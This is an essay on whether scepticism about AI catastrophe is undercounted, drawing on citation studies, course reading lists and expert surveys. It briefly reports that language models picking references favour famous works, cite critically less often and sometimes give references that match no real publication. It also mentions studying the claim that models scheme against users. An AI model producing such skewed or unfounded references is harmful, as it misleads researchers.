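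In *The incidence and role of negative citations in science*, Catalini, Lacetera and Oettl (2015) looked for criticism among the 762,355 citations in 15,731 articles from the *Journal of Immunology*. Immunologists labelled 15,000 of the citations by hand, marking a citation as negative if it reported a failure to replicate, a disagreement or an inconsistency. The researchers then trained a program on these labels to classify the rest. Only 2.4% of the citations were negative, but 7.1% of the cited papers received at least one negative citation.

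The criticised papers had a higher median number of citations than the others from publication onwards. Critics were more likely to work in the same discipline as the people they criticised and to be their former co-authors, or co-authors of their co-authors, though they usually worked at least 150 miles away. Catalini and colleagues compared criticised papers with similar uncriticised ones and found only a small drop in later citations, which took about eight years to appear.

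Other studies give much higher rates, mostly because they define criticism differently. *Citing Less Critically* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,746 papers from three natural language processing conferences and classed 19% of the citations as contrasting, 21% as supporting and 60% as mere mentions. Its "contrasting" category includes any older method that a new paper claims to beat, a comparison that is standard in that field and often implies no disagreement. *Selective and deceptive citation in the construction of dueling consensuses*, a study of the dispute over masks and COVID-19, used a strict definition, counting a citation as negative only if its author was in effect asking readers to disregard at least part of the cited work's conclusions.

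The strict definition suits AI risk best. Thorstad rejects Carlsmith's argument, for example, but his citation still raises Carlsmith's count. *Superintelligence* probably has many hostile citations too, but counting them would require reading the citing passages.

### Citation bias

Citation bias is the tendency to cite works that support a claim more often than comparable works that contradict it. The best-known demonstration concerns inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. Many specialists believed that β amyloid, a protein involved in Alzheimer's disease, builds up in patients' muscle fibres and damages them. *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (Greenberg, 2009) covers all 242 English-language papers in the PubMed index that discussed this belief, and the 675 citations linking them.

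Of the ten most important papers that reported original data, four supported the belief and six weakened or contradicted it. Three of those six together reported no affected fibres in 28 of 35 patients. The four supportive papers nevertheless received 94% of the 214 citations to this group, or about 50 each, while the six critical papers received about two each. Two of the neglected papers came from the same laboratory as all four of the popular ones, so personal rivalry does not explain the gap.

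Review articles made the imbalance worse. Greenberg traced chains of citations and found that 95% of them ran through four reviews by one research group, none of which contained new data on the question, a pattern Greenberg calls amplification. Some authors also cited contrary results as though they confirmed the belief, which Greenberg calls diversion, and others cited a colleague's hypothesis as fact. The same distortions appeared in successful grant applications. In a simulation where everyone who made the claim also acknowledged the contrary evidence available at the time, five of the six neglected papers became authorities.

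Greenberg studied a single claim that he chose himself, so his results show how severe citation bias can become but not how common it is. The direction of the bias also varies between fields. *Selective citation in scientific literature on the human health effects* found that papers reporting harm to health from bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics, were 1.5 times as likely to be cited as papers that did not. In AI research, some kinds of criticism also seem to attract more citations. *Did AI get more negative recently?* found that clearly negative papers, which mainly criticise existing methods, received more citations than the average paper of the same year.

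Researchers who criticise popular AI methods are not necessarily sceptical about catastrophe, and most take no position on extinction. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that dissenting papers are under-cited in machine learning as they were in the myositis literature.

Greenberg's method is harder to apply to AI risk because it needs comparable evidence. Ten laboratories can look for the same protein in muscle tissue, but a philosophical argument about power-seeking and a forecast of slow adoption don't test the same claim, and authors may have a good reason to cite only one of them. The method is more promising for experiments on AI models. A researcher could take the claim that language models scheme against their users, collect every paper that repeats it, and count how often those papers cite experiments that weaken it. Review articles could also amplify claims in this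 field, although arXiv's restriction on unreviewed review articles may now slow this.

### Who writes with whom, and who mentions whom

If criticism mostly comes from people close to the author, two groups that seldom work together may ignore each other more than they argue. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (December 2025), Roytburg and Miller measured how separate the AI safety and AI ethics communities are. They started with 102,329 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at twelve conferences: four on machine learning and AI, five on language processing and three on ethics or security. They kept papers that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to discard those that were not about either subject. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

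The researchers classified 2,874 papers as pure safety because they matched only safety keywords, 2,959 as pure ethics because they matched only ethics keywords, and 609 as a mix of the two. They classified authors the same way, based on their papers, and linked two authors if they had written a paper together. They included only the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, to keep the network from being too sparse.

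Most collaborations (83.1%) stayed within one community. The figure was 73.5% for safety researchers alone and 68.2% for ethics researchers. The overall figure is higher than both because a collaboration across the divide counts once in the total but also counts against each community separately. For every 100 collaborations across the divide, these percentages imply about 277 between safety researchers and 214 between ethics researchers, so 491 of 591 collaborations, or 83.1%, stayed within one community. If authors from two groups of roughly these sizes had chosen partners at random, only about half of the collaborations would have stayed within one group.

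The percentages fit together exactly if every collaboration is within safety, within ethics, or between the two. But 51% of the authors in the network had published on both subjects. These authors were presumably left out or assigned to one side, and either choice could make the communities look more separate than they are.

Roytburg and Miller's second headline result, that contact between safety and ethics research depends on a few people, is weaker than it sounds. They looked for the shortest chain of co-authors connecting each safety researcher to each ethics researcher, and found that the best-connected 5% of authors lay on 88.1% of these chains. (The abstract attributes the figure to 5% of papers, but the detailed results rank authors.) But when they shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random among the same authors, the top 5% still lay on 86.4% of the chains. Most of the concentration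 therefore arises because a few scientists have very many co-authors, as in most research networks. A better sign of separation is that only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs could be connected in five steps or fewer, compared with 21.5% under random labels.

Even a perfect measurement of this network would reveal little about dissent. Co-authorship shows who works together, but people can read and cite strangers' work. The study also left out preprints, books and forum posts, where much of the argument about catastrophe appears. Most importantly, ethics research is different from scepticism. A paper on bias in facial recognition doesn't address whether AI could cause extinction, and neither does a safety paper on making image classifiers more robust.

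Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, examined how AI ethics and AI safety papers discuss each other's field. They gathered 1,775 ethics papers from two conferences and 1,780 safety papers, including preprints from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. They then used a language model to rate how far each paper engaged with the other field. By its ratings, 75% of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never referred to the other field, and 95.4% of all papers had no substantial engagement with it.

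Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe this majority as disengaged, by which they mean deliberately refusing to discuss the tensions. That is probably unfair to most of the papers, since someone writing about noisy data has no particular reason to discuss the politics of AI ethics. Among ethics papers that referred to safety research, 5.5% rejected its framing outright, for example by arguing that fear of future threats obscures present harms. Only 0.9% of safety papers that referred to ethics research rejected its framing outright. These percentages represent a few dozen papers at most, and the researchers checked the model's judgements partly by reading its reasons, which may have made them more likely to agree with it. But the result suggests that open criticism comes mainly from ethics papers, and that silence is far more common than criticism in both fields.

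### Where the sceptics' case is published

Neither study counted sceptics. Swoboda and colleagues came closest in January 2025, when they reported their impression that critics of extinction risk seldom develop their case in scholarly work. Their examples from the media include a conference speech by Gebru, an interview with Melanie Mitchell in a Spanish newspaper, and remarks by Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs. The main scholarly exception they name is a 2022 paper by the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon.

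Swoboda and colleagues wrote out three popular objections as formal arguments and then assessed them. One is that talk of extinction distracts from present harms; they call the others the Argument from Human Frailty and the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument. They did not try to reproduce any particular critic's reasoning exactly. Their work is useful, but scholars who want an academic source for the distraction argument may now cite a paper that finds much of it unsupported. When Roytburg and Miller described the argument, they cited both a magazine article by Gebru and the paper by Swoboda and colleagues. A database that leaves out magazines would count only the second citation.

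The 139 references in Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy's 2023 survey of sceptical views offer a rough check on the claim that sceptics publish mainly in the media. The table below puts each reference in one category according to where it appeared. Newsletters and posts on the site Medium count as blogs, magazine opinion pieces count as press, and preprints, book chapters and unpublished manuscripts count as other papers.

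| Where the cited work appeared | Entries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Newspapers, magazines and news sites | 47 | 34% |
| Blogs and newsletters | 45 | 32% |
| Web pages and reports from organisations | 13 | 9% |
| Academic journals | 11 | 8% |
| Other papers | 10 | 7% |
| Forum posts | 7 | 5% |
| Podcasts, talks and videos | 4 | 3% |
| Wikipedia | 2 | 1% |

Two-thirds of the entries come from the press or blogs, and only 21 (15%) are academic papers of any kind. Even that figure overstates the amount of scholarly scepticism, because the eleven journal articles include Alan Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence and a philosopher's article about experts who make claims outside their field. Two of the eleven have plainly sceptical titles, "Why general artificial intelligence will not be realized" and "The Emperor of Strong AI Has No Clothes".

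The count fits what Swoboda and colleagues noticed, but it has limits. Opponents of scepticism compiled the list, and they may have found newspaper columns easier to answer than technical papers. The list also includes replies to sceptics, such as four posts from the blog of the mathematician Olle Häggström. A few entries could go in a neighbouring category, though moving them would hardly change the totals. More importantly, there is no matching count of writing by people worried about AI, which would also include many blog and forum posts. This list alone therefore cannot show that sceptics rely on informal formats more than their opponents do.

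One entry in the list also shows how little a citation reveals about how an author uses a source. Trammell wrote an essay explaining that believers can feel too secure because doubters drop out early. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy cite it in their survey, but suggest instead that this process may explain why so many poor sceptical arguments circulate in public. That comes close to what Greenberg called diversion, but it would look like any other reference in a citation count.

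### Comparing matched works

Comparing individual works is a direct way to check whether one side gets more citations. The works have to be in the same format and about the same age, because a book from 2014 has had more than a decade longer to collect citations than an essay from 2025. All the totals should come from one database on one day and be divided by the number of years since publication.

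Nobody seems to have published such a comparison for AI risk. Five reasonable pairs are easy to find, though each has its own difficulty. Most of the works in them have already been discussed here. The others are Müller and Cannon's article; Carlsmith's long paper on power-seeking AI, which appeared as a preprint in the same year; and "AGI Ruin", Yudkowsky's 2022 forum post listing reasons to expect catastrophe.

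| Format and date | Work arguing for danger | More sceptical work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular book, 2025 | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | *More Everything Forever* | Becker also covers space colonies and immortality, so some citations will have nothing to do with AI |
| Web essay, April 2025 | "AI 2027" | *AI as Normal Technology* | Authors who contrast the two will cite both |
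| Conference position paper, 2026 | *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* | Ge and the Bastanis on the growth of AI capabilities | Both are only months old |
| Forum post, 2022 | "AGI Ruin" | Grace's *Counterarguments* | Most replies are forum posts, which databases do not read |
| Academic paper, 2022 | Carlsmith on power-seeking | Müller and Cannon | One is a book-length preprint and the other a journal article |

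Filling in the numbers would make a good illustration, but five pairs could not prove much. If neither side had an advantage, each pair would be like a coin toss, and all five would still favour the same side about one time in sixteen. By the usual statistical standard, a result is too weak to rely on if chance would produce it more than one time in twenty, so even five pairs that all favoured the same side would not be enough.

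The choice of works matters as much as their number. A person who knows which works are famous will tend to pick those and miss the articles that nobody cited. Replacing *More Everything Forever* with *The AI Con* might reverse the result for the first pair. A few works also receive most of the citations, so an average over five pairs could depend almost entirely on one book. A convincing study would need hundreds of works, selected by a rule fixed before anyone looked at the counts, and a reader to separate citations that agree with a work from those that criticize it. Even then, citation shares would not measure how much of informed opinion supports a view.

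### When AI chooses the references

Researchers increasingly ask language models to suggest references or draft related-work sections. If the models tend to suggest works that already have many citations, whichever side of the debate has an early lead in citations will extend it.

Liu and colleagues tested six models on the language-processing papers described earlier. They removed each sentence with citations, showed the model the sentences on either side, and asked it to write a replacement with the same number of real references. For a given type of citation, the works the models chose were cited 1.3 to 4.5 times as much as those the human authors chose. The models were also less critical. Between 11% and 17% of their citations were contrasting, compared with 19% for the humans. The models replaced 12.5% to 31.1% of contrasting sentences with supporting ones, but fewer than 8% of supporting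 sentences with contrasting ones.

The models' preference for popular works was stronger when the citation was critical. Human authors often cite recent, little-known papers when they disagree with something, while the models cited older, more famous ones. If models chose the citations, a new paper sceptical of AI risk, or a new reply arguing that the risk is serious, would be at a disadvantage. But the models also cited more authors outside the writer's circle of collaborators than human authors did, which could help two communities that rarely mention each other.

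*Who Gets Cited?* (2025) summarises earlier experiments in which models also strongly favoured highly cited work and prestigious venues. Those models favoured recent papers, whereas Liu and colleagues found the opposite, so the effect of a paper's age remains unclear. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5.1 and the others that Liu and colleagues tested, and many of the references in that experiment could not be matched to any real publication. Tools that search a database before answering should make fewer such errors.

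The problem remains when the references are real. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models random sets of 30 real papers, drawn from a pool of 120 on a method for making neural networks smaller. The models saw the true titles and abstracts, but with invented authors, scrambled dates and no citation counts. Each model could cite at most ten papers per set. If the models had chosen at random, the most popular tenth of the pool would have received 15.6% of the citations. It received between 23.3% and 30.2%, depending on the model. Even models from different companies largely favoured the same papers.

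Eight human experts who chose from the same sets showed no detectable shared preference, though one of them made most of the choices. The models' shared preference therefore cannot come only from the papers' fame. Something in the titles and abstracts also makes the models favor certain papers, so a scholar who consults three different AI tools may find that all three omit the same ones. Alemohammad and colleagues found that even the best mixture of models removed less than half of the excess concentration.

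Their papers were all on one technical subject with no obvious sides, so the experiment cannot show whether models pass over sceptical or worried arguments about AI. The same method could test that with equal numbers of abstracts from each side. In trial runs without a limit on references, the models cited 22 to 27 of the 30 papers and showed no measurable favouritism, so a researcher who asks for a long list will probably miss less than one who asks for the ten best.

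## What courses and reading lists assign

A student may get a reading list before having any view on AI risk and may never read much else about it, whereas people who ask an AI tool for references usually know something about the subject. Instructors also borrow from one another. *An Analysis of Distributed Systems Syllabi With a Focus on Performance-Related Topics* (2021), which examined courses on networks of cooperating computers, mentions a possible "reinforcement bias" in its sample because many instructors consult model curricula or take ideas from established courses elsewhere. *Have We Reached Consensus?* (2020) gives the example of a UCLA syllabus that credits similar courses at four other universities.

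People who teach about AI risk also borrow material. BlueDot Impact, an organisation that trains people to work on AI safety, runs an introductory course on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The organisers of *AGI Strategy for Leaders in Government*, a five-week programme with two hours of reading and videos per session, adapted that material from BlueDot's course. If BlueDot leaves out a critic, the programme's participants may not read that critic either, even though its organisers never decided to exclude the critic.

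### Coding a reading list

Counting the sceptical titles on a list is not enough, because an instructor can include an objection just to dismiss it. A simple coding scheme puts each item in one of three groups:

- **Own words:** a critic makes the case directly.
- **Summary and rebuttal:** someone else describes the critic's objection in order to answer it.
- **No dissent:** the item contains no serious objection.

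What counts as dissent depends on the course. In an AI safety course, it is the view that catastrophe is unlikely or that the case for it is weak, while in a course on present harms it may be the view that AI could kill everyone. A neutral survey of a disagreement fits none of the groups well, so a coder should note it separately. The coder should also record each item's format and length and whether it is required, because a required ten-minute video will probably reach more students than an optional forty-page paper.

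Four public lists illustrate this. BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy* is a free introductory course that takes 25 hours. *Week 4* of a fellowship from MIT AI Alignment, a student group, covers ways AI could cause a catastrophe. *I designed an AI safety course (for a philosophy department)* is a LessWrong post in which a philosophy instructor describes a university course. *Rebutting Skeptical Arguments About AI Existential Risks* is a web page by PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in AI development.

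| List | Date | Required items | Optional items | Sceptics in their own words | Dissent in summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot, ten reading pages | January–June 2026 | 30 | 29 | One required, written jointly with opponents; three optional | Two required, one optional |
| MIT AI Alignment, week 4 | 2026 | 5 | 19 | None | None |
| Philosophy course | Autumn 2023 | 34 | 2 | None | None |
| PauseAI's page of objections | Undated | 6 claims | – | None | All six, each with a rebuttal |

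These codes are provisional because they rest mostly on titles and authors, and a long paper may discuss objections that its title doesn't mention. The BlueDot totals count a few readings twice, and students choose between some of the pages, so nobody has to read all 30 required items.

### What the safety courses include

In February 2026, a page of BlueDot Impact's *Unit 2* covered whether AI progress would get faster, and all three required readings concerned disputes about the future of AI. One was the joint article by the "AI 2027" team and Narayanan and Kapoor. BlueDot allowed 50 minutes for the three, out of 500 minutes of required reading on the ten pages. But the more plainly sceptical pieces were optional: "The case for multi-decade AI timelines", "The implausibility of intelligence explosion" and "GPT-5: The Case of the Missing Agent".

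Judging by their titles, all three are about how fast AI will improve. Someone can expect AGI in forty years and still think it will be dangerous. A student could therefore read everything on the page without encountering Thorstad's objection that power can be useful to an agent without the agent pursuing it. The joint article is also an odd substitute for a sceptical one, since its title suggests that it is about common ground.

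By April, another page in the same unit, on the intelligence explosion, listed the joint article as optional. BlueDot Impact also offered a piece "dissecting" *AI as Normal Technology* as optional reading, but neither page included the original essay. Similarly, the unit on projected progress in a different BlueDot Impact course required two chapters of Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* and made "Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve" optional.

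One of February's required readings, on why people disagree about when powerful AI will arrive, appears to be an essay Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse wrote for BlueDot itself. A good summary can save students many hours, and a newcomer might learn more from it than from a technical paper by either side. But the summariser decides which objections matter and how strong they sound.

BlueDot has since revised the course. The late September 2026 outline, also called *AGI Strategy*, includes a section in the fourth unit that examines objections. The earlier counts may therefore understate how much dissent students now encounter. The section follows units on the race to AGI, the drivers of progress and the pathways to harm. If Trammell is right about who stays for later rounds of an argument, some of the people most likely to find the objections convincing will have left before they reach it.

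The MIT list is more one-sided. Its five core items include two videos and the one-sentence statement on extinction risk that researchers signed in 2023. The other 19 include "AI 2027", Carlsmith's paper and an essay by MIRI. Kasirzadeh's paper adds some variety by distinguishing sudden existential catastrophes from ones that build up gradually, but none of the 24 items has a title or author that suggests scepticism. The list covers only one week of a longer fellowship, and that week's stated aim is to explain what could go wrong, so the fellowship as a whole would be less one-sided if another week covered objections.

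The philosophy instructor wanted an alternative to BlueDot's earlier curriculum, AI Safety Fundamentals, and combined philosophy and AI safety with the social study of science, which made the reading list broader. Students read Daniel Dennett on machine consciousness, Sheila Jasanoff on risk and responsibility, and a taxonomy of the risks of language models. On how dangerous AI might become, they read Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Soares and Russell, among others, but nobody known for arguing that catastrophe is unlikely. At least nine of the 34 required readings are book extracts, and people who argue that catastrophe is unlikely had published little in book form.

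A commenter on the post pointed out that nearly all the reading came from one perspective, close to that of LessWrong and effective altruism. The commenter expected to agree with the instructor against most critics at least 80% of the time, but worried that students wouldn't be able to tell facts everyone accepts from the instructor's best guesses, or from claims the instructor was sure of but other professors might think crazy. Another commenter suggested "teaching the controversy" with articles and tweets by LeCun. Others thought LeCun's arguments were poor, and one said assigning bad arguments for students to refute would start to feel like gloating.

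The lists also overlap. Four of the MIT titles appear on BlueDot's pages, and two, including Bostrom's "The Superintelligent Will", appear in the philosophy course. Some of the overlap may come from copying, though instructors working independently would probably also assign the best-known papers in a field.

A PauseAI page describes six sceptical claims in a few sentences each, such as that AI cannot have goals of its own or that regulation will prevent the risks. It answers each claim just as briefly and concludes that the sceptical arguments "generally exhibit flawed reasoning". It does not quote or name any sceptics. Because the page summarises a survey by Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, who also oppose the sceptics, readers get the objections third-hand.

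The page also uses "AI drives theory" to answer the claim that AI cannot have goals or autonomy. This theory is close to the instrumental convergence argument that Thorstad disputes, but the page does not mention any dispute. Such a page is a bad choice for an instructor who wants one reading on the sceptics, although nobody expects a campaign group to present its opponents' case at length.

### What the ethics courses leave out

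AI ethics courses could have the opposite gap, and researchers have studied their syllabi for longer. *What Do We Teach When We Teach Tech Ethics?* (Fiesler, Garrett and Beard, 2019) examined 115 technology ethics syllabi that instructors had shared in a public collection. *More Than “If Time Allows”* (Garrett, Beard and Fiesler, 2020) examined 31 AI ethics courses. Bias appeared in 87% of them and automation in 71%. "Future of AI", a category that included both superintelligence and the future of jobs, appeared in 26%, or eight courses. Some other courses mentioned the possible existential threat from AI under philosophy.

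Raji, Scheuerman and Amironesei (2021), in *You Can't Sit With Us*, surveyed 254 AI ethics courses at 132 universities and could read the full syllabus for 84. The readings depended on the department. Computer science courses often listed Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, along with textbooks on professional ethics, while courses in the humanities and social sciences favoured books such as Safiya Noble's *Algorithms of Oppression* and Virginia Eubanks's *Automating Inequality*. They don't report how many courses assigned each book, and they count Bostrom among authors with a background or post in computing, which is questionable because he is a philosopher. They also found no course that explicitly planned to discuss the limits of its own discipline's approach, so AI safety is not the only field short of self-criticism.

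The most recent of these studies suggests that courses now cover little about catastrophe. In *Mapping Social and Environmental Dimensions in AI Ethics Education*, Hooper (2026) analysed 24 university syllabi from 2023 to 2025 and sorted their topics into four categories. Only 9 of the 285 coded topics (3%) concerned future possibilities, such as AGI and the singularity, while 127 concerned AI's present uses and the problems they raise. The environment, Hooper's main interest, also accounted for only nine topics.

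Garrett and colleagues counted the courses that mentioned a subject at all, whereas Hooper counted topics, so the difference between 26% and 3% does not show a decline. If eight of 31 courses each listed one future topic among twelve, the first method would give 26% and the second about 2%. Hooper found the syllabi through Google and coded them largely alone, with a second scholar checking the decisions. Hooper might also have coded a class on aligning AI with human values as practical guidance. Even so, these instructors clearly gave most of their time to other subjects.

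Fewer studies count individual readings. *A Justice Lens on Fairness and Ethics Courses in Computing Education* (2025) reports that the most common main readings in its sample were Cathy O'Neil's *Weapons of Math Destruction*, in four courses, and *Fairness and Machine Learning*, in three. Narayanan co-wrote the second, so some students may know one of the best-known sceptics as an expert on fairness without reading the case for catastrophe he disputes. The data ethics course whose reading list appears as *Syllabus* begins with disinformation, and its author writes that cutting the material to a reasonable length was very tough. An instructor with only a few weeks has to leave out important work, almost regardless of how they choose the readings.

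Some general courses cover existential risk as well as harms such as bias and misinformation. *The Essentials of AI for Life and Society* (2025) describes a university course for students of all subjects that has separate weeks on bias, misinformation and "AI Alignment and Existential Threats". The week on existential threats is the 13th of 14.

The non-profit Open Syllabus has the best data for a larger study. Its archive contained over 20.9 million syllabi from around the world, according to *Course-Skill Atlas* (2024), although only about half of syllabi list assigned readings. Nobody seems to have used the archive to publish a comparison of the main books on each side of the AI risk debate. As with citations, a fair comparison would have to allow for the books' ages and for instructors who assign a book for students to criticise. It would miss BlueDot and student fellowships, because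 the archive covers higher education.

### Recruitment and the testing of arguments

In 2022 and 2023, as university clubs, retreats and workshops on AI risk multiplied, some people in effective altruism worried that the organisers had the wrong incentives. An organiser who wants more people to work on AI safety can succeed with a flawed argument if it is compelling enough. Many organisers were not experts in machine learning. Participants might skim the reading, defer to the discussion leader and leave convinced of a conclusion they could not defend. An organiser might also quote the share of researchers who fear a catastrophe without mentioning that experts disagree widely.

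BlueDot Impact, which has trained 12,000 people, is open about recruiting. Its mission, according to *About this blog*, is "to build the workforce that protects humanity". It presents its introductory course as a launchpad for a career in AI safety, lists the employers of former students and devotes the last unit to how students can contribute. A group that measures itself by how many people take up the work has little to gain from a student who finishes the course and decides that the danger is exaggerated, even if that student reasoned well.

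BlueDot Impact's course may not reach many undecided people. BlueDot Impact describes the intended student as someone who has read some essays, watched the talks and come to doubt that AI companies have a serious plan. The course is therefore less likely than a university class open to everyone to form people's first opinions, and more likely to strengthen the opinions they have. BlueDot Impact does promise that students will meet people who can test their thinking. It also consulted more than 50 AI safety experts when designing its courses. Their disagreement was about how to respond to the danger, with proposals ranging from central government control of AI to complete decentralisation.

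A common defence is that a course about a problem need not spend equal time on whether the problem exists. A class on treating malaria doesn't spend half its sessions on whether malaria is serious, and students on an AI alignment course have usually chosen the subject. Equal time would also mislead students if one side had much better arguments. Some people in AI safety add that a person can do useful technical work without being able to defend the whole case that AI is dangerous.

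This defence works well for a technical course but less well for an introductory one. AI researchers still disagree a good deal about how likely a catastrophe is, whereas doctors agree that malaria kills people. BlueDot also invites people to change careers, and the size of the danger is one of the main things they need to know before deciding. A short, serious treatment of the best objections would take perhaps two hours of a 25-hour course.

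### Telling fair selection from bias

A reading list may lack sceptics because there is little scholarly criticism to assign. About 16 of the philosophy course's required readings, those in weeks 4 to 6 and 8 to 10, bear on how powerful or dangerous AI might become. Suppose the instructor had picked them at random from all the suitable work. If 5% of that work was sceptical, the chance of picking no sceptics would be 44% (0.95^16). If 15% was sceptical, it would be only 7%. Nobody has measured the real share, so it is hard to tell whether criticism was scarce or the instructor chose readings by viewpoint.

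Better evidence would come from how instructors choose readings. They could write down their standards for length, clarity and expertise before searching, then apply them to both sides. An instructor who rejects a sceptical essay as too informal but assigns an equally informal video about extinction is using a double standard. So is an ethics instructor who calls *Superintelligence* speculative but assigns speculation about how automation will change work. An instructor who assigns a summary of a critic's work instead of the original could email the critic to ask whether the summary is accurate.

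The questions students are given also matter. In *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* (2025), the computer scientist Boaz Barak introduces a university course in which students consider whether each safety concern will get better or worse as AI systems grow. A student can answer either way and still do well, which is harder in a course week devoted only to explaining why advanced AI is dangerous.

Instructors could also test what students learn by asking them, before and after the course, to estimate the risk and write the strongest case against their own view. If nearly everyone became more worried but few could state a good objection, the course would probably be persuading more than teaching. A commenter asked the philosophy instructor to collect data on how students responded. BlueDot, which has thousands of students a year, could run a much larger test by giving some groups the objections in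 the first week and others in the fourth.

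## Are dissenting views undercounted?

Readers can't tell from the texts alone whether a view is undercounted. They also need to decide whose opinions matter and find out how many of those people hold the view. A reading list with one sceptic among thirty authors looks unfair if a third of qualified people are sceptics, but about right if one in thirty is.

### The undercounting ratio

The undercounting ratio compares the two shares:

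Undercounting ratio = share of a view in a body of texts ÷ share of the view among a defined group of qualified people

A researcher can check whether a view is undercounted by dividing its share of the texts that take a side by its share of the group being studied. A ratio below 1 means the view is rarer in the texts than in the group. Suppose a researcher collects 200 texts about AI, of which 140 take no position on catastrophe, 48 argue that the danger is serious and 12 argue that it is not. Only 60 texts take a side, so the sceptics' share is 12 ÷ 60, or 20%. If 40% of the group are sceptics, the ratio is 0.20 ÷ 0.40, or 0.5. Dividing by all 200 texts instead would give the sceptics a share of 6%, and would make almost any view look neglected.

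The same 60 texts give very different results with other groups. All the shares in this table are invented:

| Group used as the baseline | Share who are sceptics | Undercounting ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Authors of machine learning papers | 40% | 0.5 |
| AI safety researchers | 10% | 2.0 |
| Forecasters with good records | 80% | 0.25 |
| General public | 25% | 0.8 |

Each baseline has strengths and limits. Machine learning authors know how the systems work, but many have never studied the arguments for catastrophe. Safety researchers have studied those arguments, but most people who found them weak dropped out earlier. Forecasters have proved their skill on questions that resolve within a few years, but that skill may not carry over to questions about extinction. The public has as much at stake as anyone, but a comparison with the public can only show whether the texts are representative,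 not whether they neglect expertise.

The ratio depends just as much on how a sceptic is defined. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 20% thinks extinction unlikely. Yudkowsky's followers would consider that person a sceptic, but almost everyone else would consider them an alarmist. Researchers have to set a threshold before calculating the ratio and apply it to both the texts and the people, which is difficult because few texts state a probability.

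### What experts tell surveys

The newest figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with outstanding forecasting records. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the answers from May and June 2026. Two larger surveys, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025), covered people who write AI papers. The second appeared in a journal in October 2025, two years after the researchers collected the answers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), a much smaller study, also asked what experts knew about AI safety.

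| Who answered | When | Replies | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | May–June 2026 | Standing panel | Median chance that AI kills over 10% of humanity by 2100: 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
| People at a meeting of AI safety leaders | February 2026 | 59 who agreed to publication | Median 25% chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 |
| arXiv authors (O'Donovan and colleagues) | June–July 2024 | 4,260, or 4% of those invited | 3% named existential risk as their greatest worry |
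| Mostly machine learning authors and students (Field) | Published 2025 | 111, about 10% | 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated |
| Authors from six leading AI venues (Grace and colleagues) | October 2023 | 2,778, or 15% | Median 5% chance of outcomes as bad as extinction |
| Superforecasters | 2022 | 88 | Median 0.38% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 |

By these figures, 42% of the AI authors were sceptics in 2023 if a sceptic is someone who gives extremely bad outcomes less than a 5% chance, and 62% were if the threshold is 10%. None of the 59 people at the safety meeting gave less than 5%, so the ratio can't be calculated with a 5% threshold and the meeting as the baseline. A critic of the meeting's survey thought the organisers had invited people partly because they already shared a cluster of ideas.

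The LEAP panel's experts have varied backgrounds. Of the 277 who answered an earlier round of questions in 2025, 63 were computer scientists and 97 worked at policy think tanks, according to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025). The panel's 2% and 10% are also conditional forecasts, each assuming a particular pace of progress.

O'Donovan and colleagues asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" A researcher who fears extinction somewhat and fraud more would name fraud. The 3% who named existential risk can therefore be consistent with the survey by Grace and colleagues, in which 38% gave at least a 10% chance to extremely bad outcomes. No single worry dominated, and even the most common, malicious use, was named by only 10.6%. Bias was named by 4.5%, which doesn't show that the other 95% dismiss it. Another 4% named alignment and control, which O'Donovan and colleagues counted separately from existential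 risk.

O'Donovan and colleagues object in turn that asking experts for the probability of extinction treats them as if they could foresee it, and hides how uncertain they are. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher who took part in the other survey and regretted it, told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that the questions encouraged baseless speculation and did not specify how extinction would happen. These are good reasons not to treat 5% as a measurement of the danger, but they count less against using the survey to find out how many researchers dismiss the danger.

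### Low response rates and old answers

Only 15% of the researchers contacted by Grace and colleagues replied to their survey, and 58% of those who replied gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. The share among everyone contacted could be anywhere from about 9%, if every nonrespondent would have given a lower chance, to about 94%, if every nonrespondent would have given at least 5%. This range is very wide, so the survey's value depends on whether worried people were more likely to reply.

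Dissenting views were probably undercounted, but not by enough to change the main result. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, points out in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, that most participants were paid, and that 95% of those who started the survey finished it. Participants who had barely thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5% median as everyone else. Grace is defending her own work, but this last comparison is hard to dismiss. O'Donovan and colleagues emailed 99,516 authors and report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started. Only 5,318 people finished, and the researchers used 4,260 of those replies, about 4% of the number emailed.

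A bigger problem is that the answers are old. Between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, the year by which surveyed AI researchers saw a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. But the share giving at least a 10% chance to extremely bad outcomes fell from 48% to 38% over the same period, while the median stayed at 5%. In the 2024 survey that Alexander cites, over half gave at least 10%, though differences in the question may explain part of the gap.

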